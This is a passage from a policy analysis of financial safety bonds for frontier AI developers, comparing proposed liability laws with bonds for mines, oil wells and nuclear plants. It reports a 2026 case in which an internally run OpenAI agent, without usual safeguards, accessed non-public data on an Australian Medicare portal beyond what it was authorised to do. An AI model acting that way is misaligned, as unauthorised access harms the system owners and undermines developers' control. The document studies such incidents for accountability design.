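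| Cause | Any harm caused by a frontier model | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls | A list that includes help with weapons of mass destruction, some autonomous crimes and evading control |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the details of the draft and notes that its language mirrors SB 53. The draft and SB 53 both deal with the risk of future harm, and the draft requires that risk to be foreseeable and imminent. A bond's trigger would have to apply the same numbers to harm that had already happened.

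Small differences in wording would determine whether large sums are paid. Suppose a model that hospitals rely on recommends the wrong doses of a drug, killing 20 patients and seriously injuring 300. These numbers are below the ARCH Act's thresholds for deaths and injuries. They exceed the threshold of 50 in the other two definitions, but a dosing error is neither a cyberattack nor an escape from control. A bond that used any of the three definitions would probably pay these patients nothing.

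The period over which officials count harm also matters. Under the ARCH Act, deaths can add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models, so 100 separate deaths linked to chatbots could count. SB 53 requires a single incident.

A fixed threshold also lets a single death decide whether the developer loses the whole bond. If a developer forfeits $1 billion at 100 deaths and nothing at 99, lawyers for both sides will fight over that one death. A bond could instead forfeit $14.2 million per death, the value of a statistical life, so the $1 billion would run out after about 70 deaths. The developer would have a reason to prevent each of those deaths, and a dispute over one victim would involve a much smaller sum.

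### Liability without security under the ARCH Act

The ARCH Act would make a court award easier to obtain because victims would not have to prove negligence. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that they cannot prove it when the evidence about design and training is inside the developers' labs. The bill would also prevent a developer from defending itself by arguing that its model acted on its own, or from using its terms of service to force victims into arbitration.

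Victims would still have to prove that a particular frontier model caused the harm, and then collect damages. The bill requires no security in case the developers that share the liability cannot pay. A state could add a bond requirement to the bill, with the bond forfeited if a judgment goes unpaid.

One clause in the Future of Life Institute bill might make financial security harder to obtain. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a developer for liability under the act. The clause is meant to stop developers from shifting liability to their business customers, but read literally, it could also void liability insurance, since an insurer promises to indemnify its customer. A bond funded with the developer's own cash would avoid the problem, but a state that wanted developers to carry insurance would need to add an exception.

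### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

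OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on September 10. Staff there noticed the email the next day and confirmed on September 15 that the portal had a vulnerability.

Cause and responsibility are unusually clear in this case. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed government websites without authorization. It is uncertain whether the harm was serious enough to forfeit a bond. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor.

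Suppose OpenAI had posted a $1 billion bond that covered harm in Australia.

| Trigger | Is the bond forfeited? | How much? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | Probably not, unless the government proves a loss | Perhaps the cost of investigation and repairs | After a lawsuit |
| Any unauthorized access to an outside computer system | Yes | $1 billion, unless the bond has a scale of smaller amounts | Mid-September at the earliest, almost three months after the breach |
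| Industry-wide losses above $1 billion | No | Nothing | – |
| Freeze on unauthorized access, payment after judgment | The money is frozen, then mostly or entirely returned | Perhaps the cost of investigation and repairs | Freeze in September, payment after a lawsuit |

A bond could set a smaller forfeit, such as 1%, or $10 million, for unauthorized access that causes no serious harm. Taking the full $1 billion would be hard to justify when a breach did little damage, but taking nothing would ignore a warning. The parties might still disagree about how many breaches there were. The agent reached four government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), so the developer could forfeit $10 million for one breach or $40 million for four.

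Hanson's formula for near misses would give a similar range. With the values used earlier, OpenAI would owe $9 million if two of the eight conditions had contributed to the harm and $81 million if four had. The system clearly acted as an agent and could do a wide range of tasks, but it would be debatable whether OpenAI monitored it negligently and whether copying data counts as theft.

A measurable event is also not useful until someone measures it. The agent had access to the portal on June 19, but nobody outside OpenAI appears to have known about it for almost 12 weeks.

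### An attack with downloaded weights

Cause and responsibility are much harder to establish when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy. Suppose a criminal downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it two years later to attack hospital computers. Thirty patients die, and the hospitals lose $2 billion. With each death valued at $14.2 million, the total harm is about $2.4 billion.

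When a developer runs a model on its own servers, investigators can ask for records of what users did. A criminal who runs a downloaded copy leaves no such records with the developer. Investigators might have to seize the criminal's computer to learn which model was on it, and might find several. If they thought there was a 60% chance that Model A wrote the attack code and a 40% chance that Model B did, a civil court would normally hold Model A's developer responsible for all the harm, because Model A was more likely than not to have written it. If four models were equally likely, the victims might win nothing. Some US courts have divided liability by market share when victims could not tell which company's drug had injured them. A court could do the same with AI models, but only if it had a sensible way to measure each model's share.

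A criminal might also have succeeded without AI. Suppose the attack had a 50% chance of success with the model and would have had a 30% chance with older tools. The model then accounts for 40% of the expected harm:

(50% − 30%) ÷ 50% = 40%

On that basis the developer would owe about $970 million of the $2.4 billion, nearly all of a $1 billion bond. A court that held the developer liable for the full amount would take the whole bond and leave another $1.4 billion to collect. Nobody could observe the 30% figure directly, and each side would hire experts to dispute it.

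The ARCH Act would settle some of these questions in the victims' favor. A developer that published a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version during the next five years. The hospital attack would fall within that period and probably count as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. But the developer could still argue that the attack was not foreseeable, so the bill removes the question of fault less completely than it does for other models.

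| Trigger | Is the $1 billion bond forfeited? | How much? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | Only if the victims can identify the model and prove that it contributed | Up to $1 billion | Several years after the attack |
| Unauthorized access by an agent the developer is running | No, because the criminal ran the model | Nothing | – |
| Industry-wide losses above $1 billion | Yes, if investigators establish that AI played a part | $200 million from each of five developers | Months after the attack |
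| Freeze when investigators identify the model, payment after judgment | The money is frozen, and forfeited if the victims win | Up to $1 billion | Freeze after months, payment after years |

The measurable-event trigger that covered the Medicare breach would not cover this attack. The industry-wide trigger would pay the victims at the hospitals without anyone identifying the model, but part of that money would come from developers that had never published any weights. A regulator could limit the pool to companies that had published weights, which would be fairer and would make publishing a powerful model more expensive.

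### Whether forfeiture rewards concealment

A borrower can't hide a missed payment from the lender, but a developer may be the only party that knows what its model did. The developer also saves more by keeping quiet when the forfeiture is larger.

Let B be the amount the developer forfeits if it reports an incident, P the extra penalty for hiding one, and q the chance that someone else discovers it. A developer that cares only about money will report when:

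B < q × (B + P), or q > B ÷ (B + P)

Suppose an incident like the Medicare breach costs the developer $10 million if it is reported or discovered, and hiding it adds a $1 million penalty, the most New York can seek for a first violation of the RAISE Act. The developer gains from reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 91%. If that chance were 10%, the penalty for hiding the incident would have to exceed $90 million to make reporting worthwhile. For a $1 billion forfeiture, the penalty would have to exceed $9 billion, which the bond could not cover.

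A regulator could instead reduce the forfeiture for developers that report incidents promptly. If the standard forfeiture were $20 million but a developer that reported promptly lost only $10 million, it would gain from reporting whenever the chance of discovery was above about 48%. A reported incident would still cost the developer $10 million, as before, so the discount would not weaken the incentive to prevent one. Rewards for whistleblowers and outside access to a developer's records would help by raising q.

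A developer facing a $1 billion forfeiture might also avoid looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs. The bond's terms would therefore have to require such reviews, with auditors checking that they took place.

OpenAI had no bond at stake when it delayed its disclosure. The company explained that it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A 72-hour reporting deadline starting on August 12 would have expired on August 15, almost four weeks before the email. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed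 deadlines. It would be sensible to pair any bond with such a duty, because failing to report would then be a breach even if the incident was minor.

### Penalties and excessive fines

A developer could also challenge a forfeiture in court by arguing that it was much larger than the harm. US contract law generally lets parties agree on damages in advance, but courts refuse to enforce an amount that is really a punishment. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law, applies the same principle to bonds. If the bond is larger than the loss, the holder can recover only the loss.

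A legislature can sometimes avoid this rule by writing the forfeiture into a statute. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), the Supreme Court let Rhode Island keep a railroad company's entire $100,000 bond after the company failed to complete a line on time. The state did not have to prove that the delay had cost it anything.

The Eighth Amendment sets a separate limit by prohibiting excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government wanted to keep all of the $357,144 in cash that a traveler had tried to take out of the country without declaring it. The money was lawful and the failure to report had done little harm. The Supreme Court held that taking the full amount would be "grossly disproportional" to the offense. A $1 billion forfeiture for the Medicare breach would invite the same objection, although how far this protection extends to corporations is less settled.

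The legal risk is smaller when the money compensates victims for proven losses, because compensation is not a fine. After the hospital attack, a court could take the full $1 billion and still not cover the victims' losses. The risk is greatest for forfeitures meant to deter near misses, where the harm is small by definition. A legislature could reduce that risk by publishing a scale of amounts in advance and tying each one to the danger the developer created. Courts have occasionally accepted similar reasoning for punitive damages. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award when actual damages were only $19,000, partly because the potential harm was much larger. The Court has since been stricter about the ratio of punitive to actual damages, so a $10 million forfeiture for unauthorized access would be much safer legally than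 forfeiture of the whole bond.

### Harm that appears after the bond is returned

When a borrower has repaid a mortgage, the lender gives up its claim on the house and its risk ends. A safety bond has no clear date when the risk ends, because criminals may go on using downloaded weights for years, and stolen medical records may not cause trouble until someone tries to use them.

The time limits in the ARCH Act suggest how long a bond might have to last. Victims would have six years to sue after they discovered an injury or should have discovered it. If a model with published weights injured someone just before the bill's five-year cutoff and the victim found out immediately, the deadline to sue would fall 11 years after the model's release. Keeping $1 billion tied up for that long would cost $880 million at 8 percentage points a year. The cutoff doesn't apply to models whose weights stay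 private, so claims over those could arise even later.

A new bond for every model would soon become unaffordable. It would be cheaper to require one bond per developer, covering every model it had ever released. As long as the developer stayed in business, old models would add nothing to the cost, and the regulator would not have to decide when each became safe. It would face that decision when a developer closed or stopped building frontier models. The regulator could then hold the money for a fixed period, perhaps reducing it each year, but victims of harm that emerged later would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

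### Who plays the lender

A bank chooses its borrowers and loses its own money if it chooses badly, so it has a reason to check them carefully and to foreclose when it has to. A regulator would hold a bond from every developer the law covered, including any it would have turned down as a lender. If the regulator returned a bond too early or failed to declare one forfeit, the victims would bear the loss.

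Political pressure could make this worse. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government was both the victim and the investigator, and it also wanted frontier developers to invest in the country. The PM&C review called for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct", but it also recommended encouraging these companies to set up research and training in Australia, partly to give the government more influence over them. Both aims are reasonable, but an official who held OpenAI's bond would know that declaring it forfeit might put an investment at risk. In September, Albanese announced that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). When reporters asked in November whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken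 the law, he did not answer directly.

Officials might also be too harsh. A regulator that could take $1 billion on its own authority could threaten a company that had offended the government. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) suggests that a similar fear shaped Anthropic's draft, and describes the company as a target of "a capricious executive branch". To block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

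Requiring a judge's approval is easier to defend for forfeiting a bond than for stopping a dangerous model. A model could cause a disaster while a court deliberates, but once the bond money is frozen, a slow court only delays payment. The freeze has to be quick, so an official could order it and the developer could ask for a prompt hearing afterwards.

The judge would rely on whoever investigated the incident. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and the evaluators would not need a license. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. For a bond, the court or regulator should choose the investigator and charge the developer for the work.

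Where the forfeited money goes also affects the regulator's incentives. A regulator that kept it would have a reason to forfeit bonds too often, while one that passed it all to victims would gain little from a difficult case against a powerful company. Regulators of mines and oil wells have often failed to secure or collect enough money, even though a polluted site is easier to find than a misbehaving model. The law could let victims ask a court for a freeze and forfeiture, so they would not have to rely on an official. This would help most when people had lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. After a breach like the Medicare one, where no individual seems to have lost much, a public official might be the only one with a reason to bring the case.

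## What bonds have achieved in mining, oil and nuclear power

As early as 1931, California required oil companies to post bonds for plugging their wells, as Boyd (2001) notes in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*. Federal law has required some form of financial assurance from nuclear plants since 1957 and from coal mines since 1977. Regulators in these industries have already faced many of the problems an AI safety bond would raise. They have done best when the bond pays for work that the company will clearly have to do, such as replanting a mined hillside. They have found it harder to secure enough money for accidents, the main thing an AI safety bond would have to cover.

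### Restoring coal mines

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires coal companies to restore the land they mine, which the industry calls reclamation. In most coal states a state agency enforces the act under federal supervision. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) explains how these agencies set a bond:

1. The company submits a plan for restoring the site. It usually has to return the land to roughly its original shape, replant it and meet water-quality standards.
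2. The regulator estimates what it would have to spend to carry out the plan if the company did not.
3. The company posts a bond for that amount.
4. The regulator recalculates the amount when the mined area or the cost of the work changes.

The company gets the money back in stages. Under the act, the regulator can release 60% of the bond once the company has refilled and regraded the land, and more once plants are growing. The regulator keeps the rest until the plants have survived for five years, or ten in dry areas.

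An inspector can check each stage by visiting the site, but companies still dispute the results. Boyd cites testimony from 1986 that companies had appealed release decisions covering 66% of mined acres in Pennsylvania. The hearing board sided with the state every time, after an average of 16 months.

Regulators can correct the size of a bond because they know what work they would be paying for. In 2017 Wyoming cut one mine's bond by almost $35 million because fuel had become cheaper and the mine could share equipment with a neighbor. Federal officials asked for another $5.7 million at a mine on Navajo land, partly because the original estimate had left out the cost of bringing in machinery.

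Coal companies forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the cost of restoring the land in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. In the other 26%, officials did not yet know whether it would be enough. Among the cases with a known result, the bond was large enough about 70% of the time. GAO did not collect data on the size of the shortfalls, so some may have been small.

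Water pollution is a common reason that bonds fall short. A regulator cannot approve a mine that it expects to pollute water in the long term, so the initial bond includes nothing for treating polluted water. If pollution appears anyway, the water may need treatment for decades, and the company may already have little coal left to sell. Boyd gives the example of Glacial Minerals, which went bankrupt in the early 1990s and left polluted water flowing from 28 mine sites in Pennsylvania. Its bonds paid for water treatment at three of them.

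An AI regulator could make the same omission. It would not approve a model that it expected to cause a disaster, so a bond based on the developer's approved plans would not cover the cost of one.

### When coal companies guaranteed their own work

The 1977 act also lets states accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay. The company needs a history of solvency and must pass one of three financial tests, the easiest of which may be having a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds cannot exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States. The federal officials who wrote these rules in 1983 thought some coal companies were very unlikely to go bankrupt.

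Peabody Energy, Alpha Natural Resources and Arch Coal, the three largest US coal companies, all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. Together they had $2.3 billion in self-bonds, according to the West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *GAO Says Get Rid of Self Bonding*. GAO's figure is about $2 billion.

The financial tests were weak because they relied on past accounts and covered the subsidiary that ran the mine but not the parent company that could drain its assets. State officials also might not know how much a company had already promised in other states, which made the 25% limit hard to enforce.

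Once a company was in trouble, regulators had no good way to get better security. The rules require a company that no longer qualifies for self-bonding to replace its self-bond or stop mining and restore the site, but stopping would cut off the income it needs to pay for the restoration. In 2015 Wyoming ordered one company to replace a $411 million self-bond, but the company went bankrupt before doing so. The state let it keep mining without a valid bond in exchange for a $61 million claim, about 15% of the self-bond, to be paid ahead of other creditors' claims if the company were liquidated. The company replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order.

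Taxpayers seem to have avoided the worst outcome. By October 2017 all three companies had completed their reorganization plans, and they had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. But this happened because the companies survived, and a self-bond is supposed to protect the public when a company fails. GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonds. The federal Bureau of Land Management had already stopped accepting them for hardrock mines, which produce metals such as gold and copper, in 2001.

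A large AI developer might ask for the same privilege because it could show billions of dollars in assets, but those assets would be just as exposed to a disaster as the shares and chips discussed earlier. However, an AI regulator would have a better reason than Wyoming to enforce a shutdown when the financial security failed, because stopping an unsafe model reduces the danger, while closing a coal mine does not repair the land.

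### Small bonds, failed guarantors and evasion

Boyd reviewed financial assurance across US environmental law, including the rules for mines, landfills, oil tankers and underground fuel tanks. Many bonds were far too small. In Pennsylvania in the mid-1980s, restoring mined land cost an average of $6,200 an acre, but the average bond was $730. GAO told Congress that states were accepting companies' own estimates without checking them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed closing-cost estimates for 100 landfill sites and found that 89 were too low, by a total of about $450 million.

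Boyd argues that the bond should equal the eventual cost if that cost is known, and that the company should have cover for the highest realistic cost if it could vary, as with a leak or a spill. Regulators have often required much less. In the first major spill under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the ship's operator had been required to show that it could pay $10 million, but the damage came to $90 million. The law based the requirement on the ship's size, type and cargo, which officials could check easily but which did not predict where the ship would run aground. An AI bond based on computing power or revenue would have a similar weakness.

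The third party behind a bond can also fail. Between 1982 and 1986, 10 to 15 sureties that backed mine restoration became insolvent and left $36 million of bonds unfunded. In 2000 the US Treasury removed Frontier Insurance, a major seller of environmental bonds, from its list of approved sureties. Most of Frontier's customers found another surety, but the waste company Safety-Kleen and the coal company AEI Resources, which had $680 million in Frontier bonds, were still looking when Boyd wrote. Other sureties did not want them because both were already short of money. A disaster at one AI developer could leave its rivals in the same position if their sureties or banks decided the whole industry was too risky.

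Self-guarantees could lose their value just as quickly outside the coal industry. Dow Corning went from a very strong AA credit rating to bankruptcy between 1994 and 1995, largely because of lawsuits over breast implants. It then argued that, because it had filed for bankruptcy, it could leave the lawsuits out of its accounts and keep guaranteeing the closing costs of a hazardous waste site in Michigan. State officials refused to allow this.

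Other companies tried to avoid the rules. Ekco Housewares filed an insurance policy that it knew was inadequate and backdated the document to hide years without cover. A court fined it $4.6 million, and an appeal reduced the fine only slightly. In another case, a large part of the assets held by a waste company's captive insurer turned out to be money that its parent company owed it. A 2001 EPA audit found that 19% of the hazardous waste facilities it studied were breaking the financial assurance rules.

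Companies might also have reason to distrust the regulator. Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, who counted limited access to cash among the main obstacles to environmental bonds, also examined the risk that a government would keep a bond after the company had earned it back. That risk gives companies a reason to resist posting a bond, or to put less effort into work that might not be rewarded.

Boyd thinks there is little to fear if the bond's terms are clear and the courts are independent. In a 1992 case, Pennsylvania refused to return a coal company's bond because polluted water was coming out of the ground next to its mine. The hearing board ruled against the state because it had not proved that the water came from the mine. The ruling protected the company, but it also shows how hard it can be to prove causation, even at a fixed site that investigators can dig up and test. Investigators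 trying to trace a cyberattack to one developer's published weights would have much less to examine.

Despite these failures, Boyd strongly supports financial assurance, because without it more companies would leave the public to pay. Assurance was also cheap. A surety bond typically cost 1% to 3% of its face value each year, and an offshore oil company could get an average of $35 million in cover for $35,000. Boyd found that warnings of mass business closures had been unjustified.

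The market took time to develop. Among companies that tried to buy pollution insurance between 1982 and 1991, 44% were refused at least once. Boyd attributes much of this difficulty to laws that made companies pay for old pollution, which insurers feared they would have to pay for too. This gives some hope that insurers' current withdrawal from AI will be temporary. But pollution insurers could learn from thousands of similar sites, and the low prices came from risks they understood well.

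### Unplugged oil and gas wells

An old oil or gas well can contaminate water unless someone plugs it. Plugging should be an easy case for a bond, because the work is routine and the regulator knows roughly what it costs. The Bureau of Land Management puts the average cost of plugging a well and restoring the land at $71,000, with some wells costing up to $200,000, according to *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision* by WORC, an advocacy group that opposes lower bonds.

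The bureau raised its minimum bonds in 2024 after government auditors repeatedly warned that they were too low. In June 2026 it proposed returning to the old amounts, which date from the 1950s and 1960s. The table shows how many wells each minimum would pay to plug at the average cost.

| Minimum bond | Current rule | Wells it would plug | Proposed rule | Wells it would plug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
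| All of a company's wells on one lease | $150,000 | 2.1 | $10,000 | 0.14 |
| All of a company's wells in one state | $500,000 | 7 | $25,000 | 0.35 |

Even the current minimum bonds are low. The bureau managed about 91,000 wells on 32,758 leases in 2024, an average of 2.8 wells per lease. Plugging 2.8 wells would cost about $197,000. For a company with 100 wells in one state, plugging them all would cost $7.1 million on average, so the current $500,000 bond would cover 7% of the cost and a $25,000 bond less than half of 1%.

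A company with a $10,000 bond on one well could forfeit the bond and save $61,000 by not plugging the well. This is much like strategic default on an underwater mortgage. The company would still legally owe the difference, as a borrower would in a recourse state, but a regulator can't collect from a company that has closed.

The Bureau of Land Management's proposed rule, *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), argues that high minimum bonds tie up money that companies could use to produce energy. It adds that officials can demand a larger bond from a risky company when they review its bond, and that current policy requires full cover from operators with more than half of their wells idle. Small operators had also raised concerns about the higher amounts, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government.

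Relying on later reviews is risky because the companies that most need a larger bond may be least able to pay for one. One Utah coal company stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013. When the state reviewed the mine in 2014, it asked the company to add $195,000 to its $445,000 bond, but the company never paid. Fortunately, officials later expected the original bond to be enough, but a $10,000 well bond leaves much less room for error.

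Public comments on the proposal closed on August 24, 2026, and the lower minimums cannot take effect until the bureau issues a final rule. Meanwhile, the bureau has given companies an extra year, until June 22, 2027, to raise their statewide bonds to meet the 2024 requirements, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*. If it issues a final rule before then, some companies may never post the larger bonds.

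Wells on state and private land add much more to the potential bill. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* used states' data to estimate that governments would spend $151.3 billion if they had to plug and clean up the wells themselves. The true figure is probably higher, because some states do not count all the pollution and regulators have not found every abandoned well.

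An AI regulator would face stronger pressure to keep bonds low than an oil regulator does, because AI developers could dispute the cost of a disaster as well as the bond's effect on their industry. Oil companies can argue that a larger bond would reduce energy production, but they can't plausibly claim that plugging a well costs almost nothing.

### What changed when Texas required insurance

A 2001 Texas law provides the best evidence that required security can improve a company's conduct. The law made oil and gas companies buy private insurance for damage they could not pay for themselves, according to the American Economic Association. Insurers based premiums on each company's finances and safety record. If small companies had been taking risks because bankruptcy protected them, their conduct should have changed the most.

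*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the state's administrative records and found that small companies produced less oil and gas after the change, and that their environmental performance improved substantially. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive drilling stopped, and Boomhower suggests it may have done more harm than good.

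A 2014 working-paper version estimated that about 6% of producers left the market immediately. Most of these were small, and they were more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of producers that stayed, oil production fell by about 4%. Problems linked to groundwater contamination also fell sharply.

The results support the fourth premise, that money at stake changes conduct, and the fifth, that the ability to raise that money separates sound companies from unsound ones. They bear on an AI bond more directly than the mortgage studies do. But insurers in Texas could look up how often a company had spilled oil or broken a rule, whereas AI insurers have no comparable record of disasters and so might judge a developer mainly by its finances. The larger companies in Texas also tended to be the safer ones, and it is not clear that this holds for AI developers.

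The law did not solve the problem of paying for abandoned wells. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reported that 31 oil companies went bankrupt in Texas in one year of the pandemic, and that more wells were abandoned afterward. Texas bases a company's bond on how many wells it has. At the time, a company with 100 wells had to post $250,000, or $2,500 per well. Virginia Palacios, who runs the watchdog group Commission Shift, warned that taxpayers would have to pay to plug the abandoned wells.

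The two findings are compatible. A company has to persuade a surety or insurer to back its bond or policy, and the worst companies may fail to do so even when the amount is small. But a state that wants the bond to pay for the clean-up needs a much larger one.

### Nuclear accidents and the limit on liability

A nuclear accident could cause more damage than a plant's owner could ever pay for. Congress dealt with this in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which guarantees the public some compensation and limits what the industry can owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describe how it works:

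1. Each plant site must have $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If the harm exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This provides about $15 billion.
3. If that may not be enough, the owners can owe another 5%, which raises the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to pay. The act does not specify where the money would come from.

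| Harm to the public | Private insurance pays | Reactor owners pay | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion ($47 million per reactor) | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion ($166 million per reactor) | $33.7 billion |

Only the insurance is in place before an accident. It costs about $1.5 million a year per site on average, or 0.3% of the cover. Reti and Weil expect AI developers to pay 10% to 14% for a catastrophe bond. The comparison favors nuclear power because the insurer's loss stops at $500 million and no US accident has ever used up this first layer.

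The reactor owners would pay their share after an accident, up to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The limit prevents one accident from bankrupting the rest of the industry, but it could delay payments to victims.

Victims would have less to prove than in an ordinary lawsuit, because reactor owners must accept all liability for harm to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of their legal defenses. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, and some families later returned money they had not spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Lawsuits continued until 2003, and the total cost was about $71 million, about half of the $140 million of cover available at the time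 of the accident.

No US accident has tested the later steps. The 2011 Fukushima disaster has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, and the Japanese government had to help pay. Liability for a similar US accident involving three reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion, because reactor owners could owe a separate payment for each of the three. Critics call the limit a subsidy, since owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of compensation at little cost to the taxpayer.

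The act does much less for deterrence. The company whose reactor failed would owe the same $166 million per reactor as everyone else. Cutting the yearly chance of a major accident by one percentage point would save the owner of a single reactor only about $1.7 million a year in expected payments. The prospect of losing a valuable plant is a much stronger incentive, and regulators inspect reactors directly. An AI developer might keep its data centers and most of its business after a disaster, so a similar scheme would have to rely more on regulation.

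AI also has far fewer companies to share the cost. Five developers would each have to owe $3 billion to match the reactor owners' $15 billion. Reactor owners can usually keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere, but AI developers might struggle to raise their share, as they might under Friedman's plan for shared liability.

The nuclear scheme also sets lower requirements for small reactors. Those below 100 megawatts need at most $74 million of insurance, depending on their capacity and how many people live nearby, and the government pays for further harm up to a total of $560 million. This works because a small reactor contains less radioactive material, but a small AI company's model may be as dangerous as a large company's.

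### What AI development has in common with a mine

Bonds have worked best when they pay for a known task at an identifiable site, with an end date and a cost that engineers can estimate. Restoring mined land fits this description, but treating polluted mine water has no clear end date, and bonds have often failed to cover it.

| What the money is for | Known task | Reliable cost estimate | Identifiable site | End date |
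|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring mined land | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treating polluted mine water | Only once pollution appears | Rough | Yes | Often none |
| Plugging a well | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the state has a record of it | Yes |
| Compensation after a nuclear accident | No | No | Yes | No |
| Compensation after an AI disaster | No | No | Only if the developer was running the model | No |

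Plugging a well also has all four features, so they are not enough by themselves. Legislators and regulators must also be willing to base the bond amount on the cost of the work, and the bond must be backed by something other than the company's own promise.

An AI disaster has at most one of these features, an identifiable site. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, investigators know where to look, as they did in the Medicare breach, but if criminals use downloaded weights, there may be no such site. A bond against an AI disaster is therefore much closer to nuclear insurance than to a mining bond, and it would need a limit and a decision about who pays for damage above it.

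Some of a developer's other duties are more like restoring a mine. If the company closed, someone would have to protect its model weights from theft, preserve records that investigators might need and respond to reports of harm from its old models. A regulator could estimate the cost from salaries and storage fees. For example, 20 staff at $400,000 each a year and secure storage at $2 million a year would cost $10 million a year, or $50 million over five years. Most frontier developers could afford a $50 million bond, and an auditor could check whether the work had been done.

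Such a bond would pay for an orderly closure, not a disaster, but it would address the real risk that a bankrupt developer might have no money left to guard its most dangerous models. It would help much less with models whose weights the developer had already published.
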